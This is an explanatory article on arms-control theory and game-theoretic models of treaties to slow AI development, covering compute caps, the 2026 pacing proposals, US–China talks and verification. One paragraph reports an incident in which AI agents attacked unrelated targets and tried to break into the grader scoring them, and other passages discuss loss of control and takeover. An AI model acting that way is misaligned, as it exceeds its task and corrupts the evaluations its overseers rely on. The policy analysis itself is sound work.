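# Arms control theory and treaties to slow AI development: incentives to cheat and the role of verification

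## Arms control and the proposals to slow AI development

Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons or their use, for the security of both. Its theory developed around nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The central difficulty is that two rivals may both be safer under a limit, while each could still gain by secretly breaking it. In 2026 more than a thousand people who run or work for the leading AI companies asked for the means to slow their own technology. Those companies are mostly in the United States and China, so a limit covering all of them would require agreement between two governments that treat each other as rivals. The proposal therefore has the structure of an arms control problem, whether or not AI is a weapon. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the pace of AI development.

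### What arms control is for

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the standard definition of arms control in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. It includes every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or lowers the political and economic cost of being ready for it. The parties do not have to trust each other or reduce their arms. A hotline between two capitals qualifies, and so does an unwritten understanding that neither side will be the first to build a certain missile.

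The aims of arms control can conflict. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are expensive, but they are hard for an enemy to find and destroy in a surprise attack, so their owner has no reason to fire early for fear of losing them. A treaty that pushed both sides from land-based missiles towards submarines would make war less likely but might well increase peacetime military spending.

Negotiators also want different things from the same talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, sorts them by what they think causes war. Those who blame arms makers and the interests around them want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first, including Schelling and Halperin, want stability, which means restricting such weapons and tolerating the rest. Those who blame particular aggressive states want advantage, through an agreement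 that binds the dangerous state more tightly than its rivals. The United States and Britain sought advantage between the world wars when they imposed a ratio on Japan of six units of naval strength to their ten. The essay acknowledges that the evidence that any of these approaches prevents war is mixed. Disarmament talks did not stop the Second World War, and scholars still dispute whether tailoring the mix of weapons has made anyone safer. The essay also argues that successful agreements tended to serve several purposes at once. Its main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles.

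Arms control treaties restrict weapons at different stages, from research to deployment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships, which was feasible because they are hard to hide and take years to build. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other states could detect them, but allowed underground tests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt largely with deployment, and at first allowed each side two defended sites. Limits on research are much rarer. Even the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and producing such weapons, does not ban research as such. Research happens in ordinary buildings, is hard for outsiders to observe, and often has peaceful uses as well. This is a problem for proposals to slow AI, because the pace of AI development depends heavily on research.

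### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers start with random values, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Computers repeat this over trillions of fragments. In later stages, developers give the model tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of checks, and adjust the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. A training run is any computation that produces or improves a model in this way.

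Training takes an enormous amount of calculation, and the industry's word for it is compute, which also covers the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. A common rule of thumb puts the text-prediction stage at six arithmetic operations per parameter per fragment of text. Take round numbers for illustration: 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments. The run then needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

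A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take nearly 5,000 years to complete a run of this size. Twenty thousand such chips working together would take about three months, and ten thousand would take about six. A developer's speed therefore depends largely on how many chips it has, and it needs a data centre with enough power to run them.

AI progress comes from better algorithms, the methods by which a model learns, as well as from chips. If researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with half the calculation, ten thousand chips can do in three months what used to take twenty thousand. A second such discovery reduces the number to five thousand. Finding these methods also takes compute, because researchers test ideas in many smaller experiments. But once someone has found a method, it is easy to copy, and an employee can take it elsewhere from memory.

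The newest factor is the use of AI to do AI research. Models now write code and help run the experiments used to develop their successors, so each improvement can speed up the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of that year and attributes it mainly to this loop. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he is unusually well placed to observe the acceleration but also has a stake in the matter.

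### What a limit on speed could bind

A government that wanted to slow AI development would have to choose what to limit. It would also have to choose between pacing and a pause. Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping. A pause is an agreed halt to capability research for a set time, during which safety research may continue.

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to the battleship. Two states could cap the number of advanced chips each may own, or the size of their data centres. Both are physical objects that inspectors can count. But if better algorithms halve the required computation every year, a fixed cap on chips allows effective training to double each year, so a treaty meant to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the cap. The same chips also serve paying customers, so a low cap takes away benefits unrelated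 to the race.

A narrower rule might forbid any single training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations, and leave data centres free to run finished models. A developer could respond by splitting the work into several runs under the threshold, or by getting more capability out of the later stages of training. An inspector would have to distinguish computers that are training a model from those running a finished one.

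Limits on research would target the source of the acceleration. Governments could restrict work on more efficient algorithms or forbid companies to hand AI research over to AI. A company could break such a rule in an office, with equipment it already owns for lawful reasons. A cap on training runs would not stop a company from using thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers, because running those copies is not a training run.

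The remaining option is to limit measured capability, so that no model may exceed an agreed score on agreed tests, however its maker achieved it. Such a limit still applies as algorithms improve. But the whole agreement then depends on the tests, and on inspectors seeing the strongest model rather than the one a developer chooses to show them. A developer may also learn that a model exceeds the limit only after training it.

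A limit on releasing models, the counterpart of an arms control limit on deploying weapons, would not be enough by itself to slow AI development, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. This limitation applies to much of what the two governments have discussed in 2026, which concerns checks before release.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the scientific heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow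 down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination "to slow down the race", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the US government. The signatures are good evidence that worry about speed is common among the people doing the work, including some at the very top. They are weaker evidence of what any company would give up, since signing committed nobody to anything. The most prominent signatories also all have American-owned employers, so the signatures don't show what their Chinese counterparts think.

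Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan. Besides the acceleration, he cited the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the grader that was scoring them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over much of the internet. He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew how to use the extra time. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour but that today's models can, and that an extra year or two of such study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

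The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
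- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to agree on such things among themselves.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

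Verification, which means collecting evidence about compliance and judging what it shows, thus comes in at both the start and the end, but the task is very different in each case. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic is there at the company's invitation, while the United States and China have not extended such an invitation to each other.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out five elements for US legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, meant to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and would govern the pace of the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Amodei still rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian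 states must not build powerful AI first. On China, he wanted coordination on safety together with firm US export controls on advanced AI chips. In the terms of the older arms control literature, this approach seeks both stability and advantage, since the United States would slow the race while keeping its lead. Agreements with such mixed motives have worked before, but it is sharply disputed whether the side that is behind would sign one. Other researchers want much stricter terms and have drafted full treaties to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability.

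The United States so far has a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei credits with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies joined and that the terms cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and by that description the accord has little to do with pacing AI development.

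### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, and they began inside their trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said that a first dialogue on AI took place during a round of trade consultations in the United States in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The outcome, in the words of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), was a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. (Elsewhere the word usually means AI far beyond human ability, and the overlap invites confusion.)

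An incident channel is arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense, because it could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not slow AI development. It is also unclear how the channel would work. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that these questions were still unanswered and that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

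US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks with China to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the ChinaTechNews report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails that might erode the US lead. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account tied to China's state broadcaster, gave a Chinese list of topics: shared definitions of a major risk and of serious loss of control; rules on which incidents a government must report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to do so; and a place for more countries in the discussion. The duty to report is the most treaty-like idea on either list, because the consequences would make it a real obligation.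 Neither list includes a limit on the speed of AI development, and a second ChinaTechNews report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), described the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow it.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. A week later, after Trump and Xi had met again, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as set for that month. Abiri suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a powerful system, arguing that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

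The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Their clearest result on AI concerned the military. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human taking part. The agreement restricts how armies use AI, but not how fast companies develop it. The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Reuters account does not include that phrase, so it is safer not to rely on it.

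Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and AsiaOne lists tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting.

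## What each side gains by cheating and by keeping its word

In a June 2026 report on its own progress towards recursive self-improvement, Anthropic argued that arms control would be much harder for AI than for earlier technologies, partly because "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). In game theory, to defect is to stop cooperating while the other side may still be cooperating. Anthropic reasoned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs are general-purpose, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

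The first two premises concern the chance of getting caught, since the chips that train a model can also serve ordinary customers. The third concerns what a country could gain by cheating. That gain isn't certain, because a country that starts six months behind has to catch up first.

None of the three settles whether the lead is worth having once a government counts the danger of building the system. Anthropic thinks that danger is serious, and warns in the same report that flaws in today's models could compound as models build their successors "until we lose control of them". A secret violator would run this risk too, probably in a hurry and without outside help. But Anthropic was writing mainly about companies, and Goldstein points out that its discussion of managing the transition never mentions China. A government may weigh the lead and the danger quite differently from a company.

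It helps to ask first whether a government would want to cheat even if it were sure it would not be caught.

### Four payoffs and three games

Suppose two governments have agreed to pause AI development, and each can either comply or race in secret. Each government then faces four possible results:

- **C**: both comply.
- **T**: it cheats, the other complies, and no answer comes.
- **R**: both race.
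- **S**: it complies while the other cheats.

Here R is the payoff when both sides race, although textbooks often use it for the reward of mutual cooperation. The gain from defection is T − C, and the gain from cooperation is C − R. What a treaty can achieve depends on the order of the four payoffs.

| Game | Order | Without an agreement | What an agreement can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Both race, though both would prefer a mutual limit | Make cheating pay less than complying |
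| Stag hunt | C > T > R > S | Both comply or both race, depending on what each expects | Give each side good reason to expect compliance |
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | Both race, and prefer racing to a mutual limit | Very little, unless its terms change the payoffs |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because T is greater than C and R is greater than S. A signed promise does not change these payoffs. A treaty has to change the consequences of cheating, for instance by exposing a violation early enough that the other side can resume its own programme, leaving the violator with R instead of T.

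The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others will stay. One who doubts them will go after the hare, and so a stag hunt can end in a race that nobody wanted. How much trust is enough follows from the payoffs. If q is the probability that the rival complies, then complying is worth qC + (1 − q)S and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)R. Complying is the better choice when

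q > (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)].

The numerator is the loss a government avoids by racing if its rival is racing too. The second term in the denominator is what it loses by racing against a rival that keeps its word.

In Deadlock, a government prefers an open race to a mutual limit, so even perfect monitoring gives it no reason to sign. One such government is enough to prevent a two-party treaty. Negotiators would have to offer it something else or propose a different limit.

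The political scientist Robert Jervis applied games of this kind to international politics in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to protect itself can make its rival less safe, and the rival's response can leave both worse off, even if neither wants conquest. Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose less by being cheated, gain less by cheating, suffer more from mutual hostility, or have better grounds to expect cooperation from the other side. He thought much depended on whether a state could tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. This is hard with AI, because a model trained to find holes in one country's networks can also find them in another's. A government that keeps training models only to avoid falling behind also looks just like one seeking dominance.

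### A worked example

To put numbers on the payoffs, one has to say what a government wants and what it fears. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does this in an economic model of a pause between two countries. Surviving is worth Y to each country, quite apart from who is in charge afterwards. Strategic control is worth a further Z. A country gets all of Z if its breakout goes unanswered, and a share χ of it if both countries comply or both race. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys Y and Z for everyone is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Active development costs c, and pausing costs the smaller amount d. Then

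C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c

S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Each line is the chance of survival times what the country has if it survives, minus the cost. The last line is for a country that complies while the other cheats. In this model, it runs the same risk of catastrophe as the cheater and has no share of control if things go well.

Gan's baseline sets Y = 1, Z = 4 and χ = ½, with catastrophe risks of 10%, 20% and 40% and costs of 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. So

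C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both countries race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both cooperated. Of the 1.5 gain from cooperation, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. The defection gain is 0.7. A country that cheats gains its rival's half of control, worth 1.8 after allowing for the 10% risk of catastrophe that exists anyway, but it loses 0.5 because its breakout doubles that risk and 0.6 in development costs.

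The numbers are illustrative. Gan says plainly that no evidence guides the values of Y and Z, and the other inputs are choices too. The example is useful for showing which changes matter, and the risk of a lone breakout matters a great deal. Hold everything else fixed and raise p₁ from 20%. The cheat's payoff falls to

T = 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5

when p₁ reaches 34%, which is exactly what complying pays. Above 34% a government would rather keep the agreement than break it, provided the rival keeps it too, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt.

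p₁ can only rise from 34% to 40%, though, because Gan assumes that one country advancing can't be more dangerous than two. At 40%, T is 2.2 and S is 0.4. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but by the formula for q each government still has to be at least 67% sure that the other will comply before it cooperates.

The incentive to cheat depends as much on the value of control as on the risk. If Z is 8 instead of 4, the threshold for p₁ rises to about 43%, which is above the model's upper limit. A government that values control that much would want to cheat at every level of risk the model allows.

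Gan's model assumes that mutual restraint always carries less risk and lower cost than a mutual race and that each country gets the same share of control either way, so deadlock can't occur. A confident leader might reject that assumption. Suppose a government expects to win 90% of control in a race but only half after a long pause, and puts the risk from a mutual race at 25%. Racing is then worth 0.75 × 4.6 − 0.8 = 2.65, slightly more than the 2.5 from complying, so this government has no reason to negotiate a pause.

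### How much danger is enough

Other writers get a much lower threshold than 34%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works with a simpler model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A lone builder gains W if its system does what it intended and loses D if the system destroys everyone, which happens with probability p. Building alone is then worse than a mutual pause when

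p > W / (W + D).

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The post treats nine times as a conservative estimate, since catastrophe here probably means extinction.

Gan's 34% follows from the same rule. In Gan's baseline, a mutual pause is worth 2.5, a successful breakout is worth 1.7 more than that, and a catastrophe is worth 3.3 less, and 1.7 / (1.7 + 3.3) = 0.34. The two models differ in the values they assign to governments, which treat catastrophe as about twice as bad as victory is good in Gan's model and at least nine times as bad in the post's. No government has ever published such a ratio, and it isn't obvious that all of their ratios would be close to nine. One reader of the post replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see fast development as the difference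 between dying and living more or less for ever.

The post also correctly notes that the harm of losing the race doesn't appear in the threshold, since T and C both describe cases in which the rival isn't building anything. But fear of losing does raise the amount of trust a government needs before it should comply. Take W = 1, D = 9 and p = 20%, which makes the game a stag hunt. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should comply once it is 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71% sure. Talk of the horrors of a Chinese or an American victory can therefore wreck an agreement even between governments that would both prefer to keep it.

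According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put p at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". A government that accepted 10% would be at the post's threshold and well below Gan's. It could reasonably describe its situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and another government that thought the risk was 50% could reasonably disagree.

The research organisation RAND has published one paper that leans towards an incentive to cheat and another that leans towards an incentive to cooperate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon frame the race as a prisoner's dilemma in the title of their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create the conditions for cooperation.

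Showing that a mutual race would be terrible isn't enough to change the game, as an example from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a standard prisoner's dilemma, with C = 3, T = 4, R = 2 and S = 0. They then lower R, the payoff from a mutual race, from 2 to 1 because a race would bring dangers such as AI takeover, misuse and nuclear instability. The order of the payoffs stays the same, so each side still wants to cheat. The game changes only when they also lower T, the payoff from racing while the rival complies, from 4 to 3. They do this because they doubt that the first country to build powerful AI could dominate the others, since rivals only slightly behind might still hold their own, steal the model or sabotage the project. T now equals C, so racing is no longer the better choice against a rival that complies.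 A slightly higher T would make cheating the better choice again, and they warn against relying on the exact figures. They could have lowered T further by counting the dangers of racing alone, many of which are the same as those of a mutual race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports the point about the prize. In its model, when the winner gains a smaller advantage, a mutual pause can be stable even if losing control would do less harm. It also finds that certainty that superintelligence is feasible encourages racing, because the country behind becomes desperate and the country ahead becomes self-confident. Moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. This is awkward for the campaign to slow AI down, because the rapid progress of 2026 that persuaded many researchers the danger is near should also persuade governments that the race can be won.

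### The trust dilemma

The fullest case that governments already face a stag hunt is Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the game a trust dilemma. Their method is to grant the people who want the United States to race most of what they believe, and to argue that restraint follows. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which means it could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival's deterrent.
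2. States know this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival.
3. A state that saw a rival about to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack the project first, so racing risks a war between great powers.
4. A system that can overwhelm armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. An advantage so large would also require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
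5. If control held, the few people exercising it could overpower their own government, so a victorious democracy might not remain one.
6. Each state therefore prefers mutual restraint to building superintelligence, as long as it believes the other is holding back.

Advocates of racing supply the first two premises, and the next three are meant to follow from them. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state will still race if it expects its rival to. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't. A state concerned only with survival would build the system, because the 10% risk is the smaller of the two.

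The argument depends on the step to the sixth premise. A decisive advantage makes losing control more dangerous, but it also makes winning more valuable, and the argument holds only if the danger grows faster. The second premise provides most of the support for this, because a state that wants only to survive gains little from ruling others, so its Z, in Gan's terms, is small. But real governments often want more than survival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance".

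The third premise also conflicts with Anthropic's argument. A rival can only attack a project it knows about. Katzke and Futerman think a project is unlikely to stay secret, because superintelligence would require enormous data centres visible to satellites. Anthropic thinks training is easy to hide. Both could be partly right, since satellites can show a data centre without showing what it is used for. The easier it is to hide a violation, the less a cheat has to fear a preventive attack, and the closer the situation comes to a prisoner's dilemma.

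If the argument holds, verification becomes much easier. Katzke and Futerman distinguish verification, which tells each side what the other is doing, from commitment devices, which change the payoffs. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's survival, but in a trust dilemma information may be enough. They give illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for cheating alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being cheated. (Their table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) With these payoffs, a government should comply if it thinks the chance that its rival will comply is above 11%. The threshold was 67% in the stag hunt at the edge of Gan's model. Inspectors might be able to give a government the first level of confidence with satellite pictures and a few visits, but the second is much harder to reach.

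A more basic objection is that payoffs depend on what governments believe, and they may not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. They also cite a warning that officials might knowingly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". A government that underestimates the risk, or accepts it, may see a prisoner's dilemma where Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma.

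A government that believes in the danger still has to judge whether its rival does. Suppose Beijing is convinced that breaking out alone would be too dangerous, but sees at most a 50% chance that Washington agrees. If it expects an unconvinced Washington to cheat, it can put the chance that Washington complies no higher than 50%. That is ample under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs but too low in the version of Gan's example that requires 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar problem for plans to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, which work only if the main governments already share certain beliefs about what AI can do.

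Katzke and Futerman reply that it would be enough for both states to show that they are reliably rational, but it is hard to see how they would do so. A speech about loss of control is weak evidence, because a government that meant to cheat would give the same one. A state gives better evidence when it accepts a disadvantage, such as by holding back its own companies before its rival has promised anything. Beijing could fairly conclude from Washington's opposition to global rules and its tighter chip restrictions that the United States fears losing more than it fears catastrophe. Inspectors can't correct that impression by confirming that some data centre is idle, although a record of compliance might do so over time.

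### What rivals know about each other

The danger of a race probably depends on how the race is going and on what each side can see of the other, though Gan's model treats it as a fixed number. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states equally.

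The two features of the race that matter most are decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning, and enmity, meaning how much a state loses when its rival succeeds. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and each state knows the other's capability, the leader's level of safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes more risk when its rival is closer. If enmity is 0.9, the leader runs no risk of disaster with a gap of 0.9, a 50% risk with a gap of 0.45, and a 90% risk with a gap of 0.09.

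Learning about a rival's capability can lower or raise risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but drop their precautions when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, the reduction in competition outweighs the loss of precautions. Risk is lowest when neither state knows even its own capability, but that is hardly possible for a government that tests its own models.

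They illustrate the results with three historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and it rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got. In the missile gap of the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have, hoping the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, but the United States raced anyway.

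Sputnik fits the model fairly well, but the missile gap is a less convincing example. By the paper's own figures, the United States had learned by 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, yet it built more than a thousand by 1965. Mistaken beliefs may have started the build-up, but they can't explain why it continued after they were corrected. The paper also uses only a few cases, chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

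The model implies a risk for an AI treaty, because inspections that prove compliance may also show two countries that they are nearly level. If the treaty then collapsed and both believed that a small lead would be decisive, the race that followed could be more dangerous than the one they had agreed to avoid. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models companies rather than states, finds that poor information can also be dangerous. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals stop. Imperfect monitoring then leads to a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the others will quit first.

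A more dangerous race helps a treaty only up to a point. It lowers R, which raises the gain from cooperation. In Gan's baseline, raising the catastrophe risk of a mutual race from 40% to 50% cuts R from 1.0 to 0.7, and the gain from cooperation grows from 1.5 to 1.8. Once that risk passes about 53%, R falls below the 0.6 that a country gets by sitting still while its rival cheats. Game theorists call this order of payoffs, T > C > S > R, the game of chicken. A government in that position would rather tolerate a violation than respond by racing. Its rival can work this out too, and then has little to fear from getting caught. Gan finds the same problem when he replaces the milder baseline with the catastrophe risks of a published scenario. A race that begins at the start of the pause then carries an 80% risk, and the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout.

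## Repeated dealings and the danger of a permanent lead

The four payoffs describe a single decision, but the United States and China will deal with each other for decades. A government tempted to cheat has to consider how its rival would respond later. That can be enough to sustain an agreement without a court to enforce it, provided the rival can still respond effectively once it discovers the violation.

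### How the future enforces a bargain

States enforce most agreements by threatening to stop complying themselves. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Two rivals can leave each other's satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots one down. Political scientists call this influence of future dealings on present choices the shadow of the future.

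To see how much weight is needed, suppose a government values a payoff one period from now at a fraction δ of the same payoff today. This discount factor reflects impatience, and also the chance that the agreement will lapse anyway. Suppose too that a violation goes unanswered for k periods, after which both sides race for good. The cheat gets T in each of the first k periods and R in every period after that, while a government that complies gets C throughout. Adding up the discounted payoffs, complying is at least as good when

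C / (1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + Rδᵏ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is what the cheater gains in each period before the other side responds, and the denominator is how far the cheater's payoff falls after the response. Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, where the delay includes the time a state needs to respond as well as the time it needs to detect the violation. If detection and response were both instant, nobody could gain by cheating.

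The payoffs from Gan's example, C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0, can illustrate this if they are treated as payoffs per quarter. Gan uses them for a single round, and they include the risk of a catastrophe that could happen only once, so this is purely an illustration. The fraction (T − C) / (T − R) is 0.7 / 2.2, or 0.318. If δ is 0.9, a payoff a year away is worth about two thirds of the same payoff now. Since 0.9¹⁰ is 0.349, which is above 0.318, complying is better even if cheating would go unanswered for ten quarters. Complying forever is worth 25, and cheating for ten quarters and then racing is worth 24.3. With an eleventh quarter, cheating is worth 25.1 and becomes the better choice.

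Two and a half years is a generous allowance, but it shrinks quickly as the prize for cheating grows:

| T, per quarter | (T − C) / (T − R) | Longest unanswered violation that still doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.318 | 10 quarters |
| 4 | 0.500 | 6 quarters |
| 6 | 0.700 | 3 quarters |
| 10 | 0.833 | 1 quarter |
| 30 | 0.948 | None |

When T is 30, a government gains 27.5 more from cheating for one quarter than from complying. The race that follows lowers its payoff by 1.5 every quarter forever, but at this discount factor that loss is worth only 13.5 today. The government would therefore cheat even if it knew its rival would find out in three months.

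The design of an agreement can also lengthen the delay before a state can respond to cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if the rules are built into the chips themselves, a state that has secretly learned to get round them can start racing at once. Its rival, even after discovering this, still has to work out how to free its own chips. An agreement that is easy to abandon looks weaker, but it lets the victim of a violation respond sooner.

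### When there may be no later round

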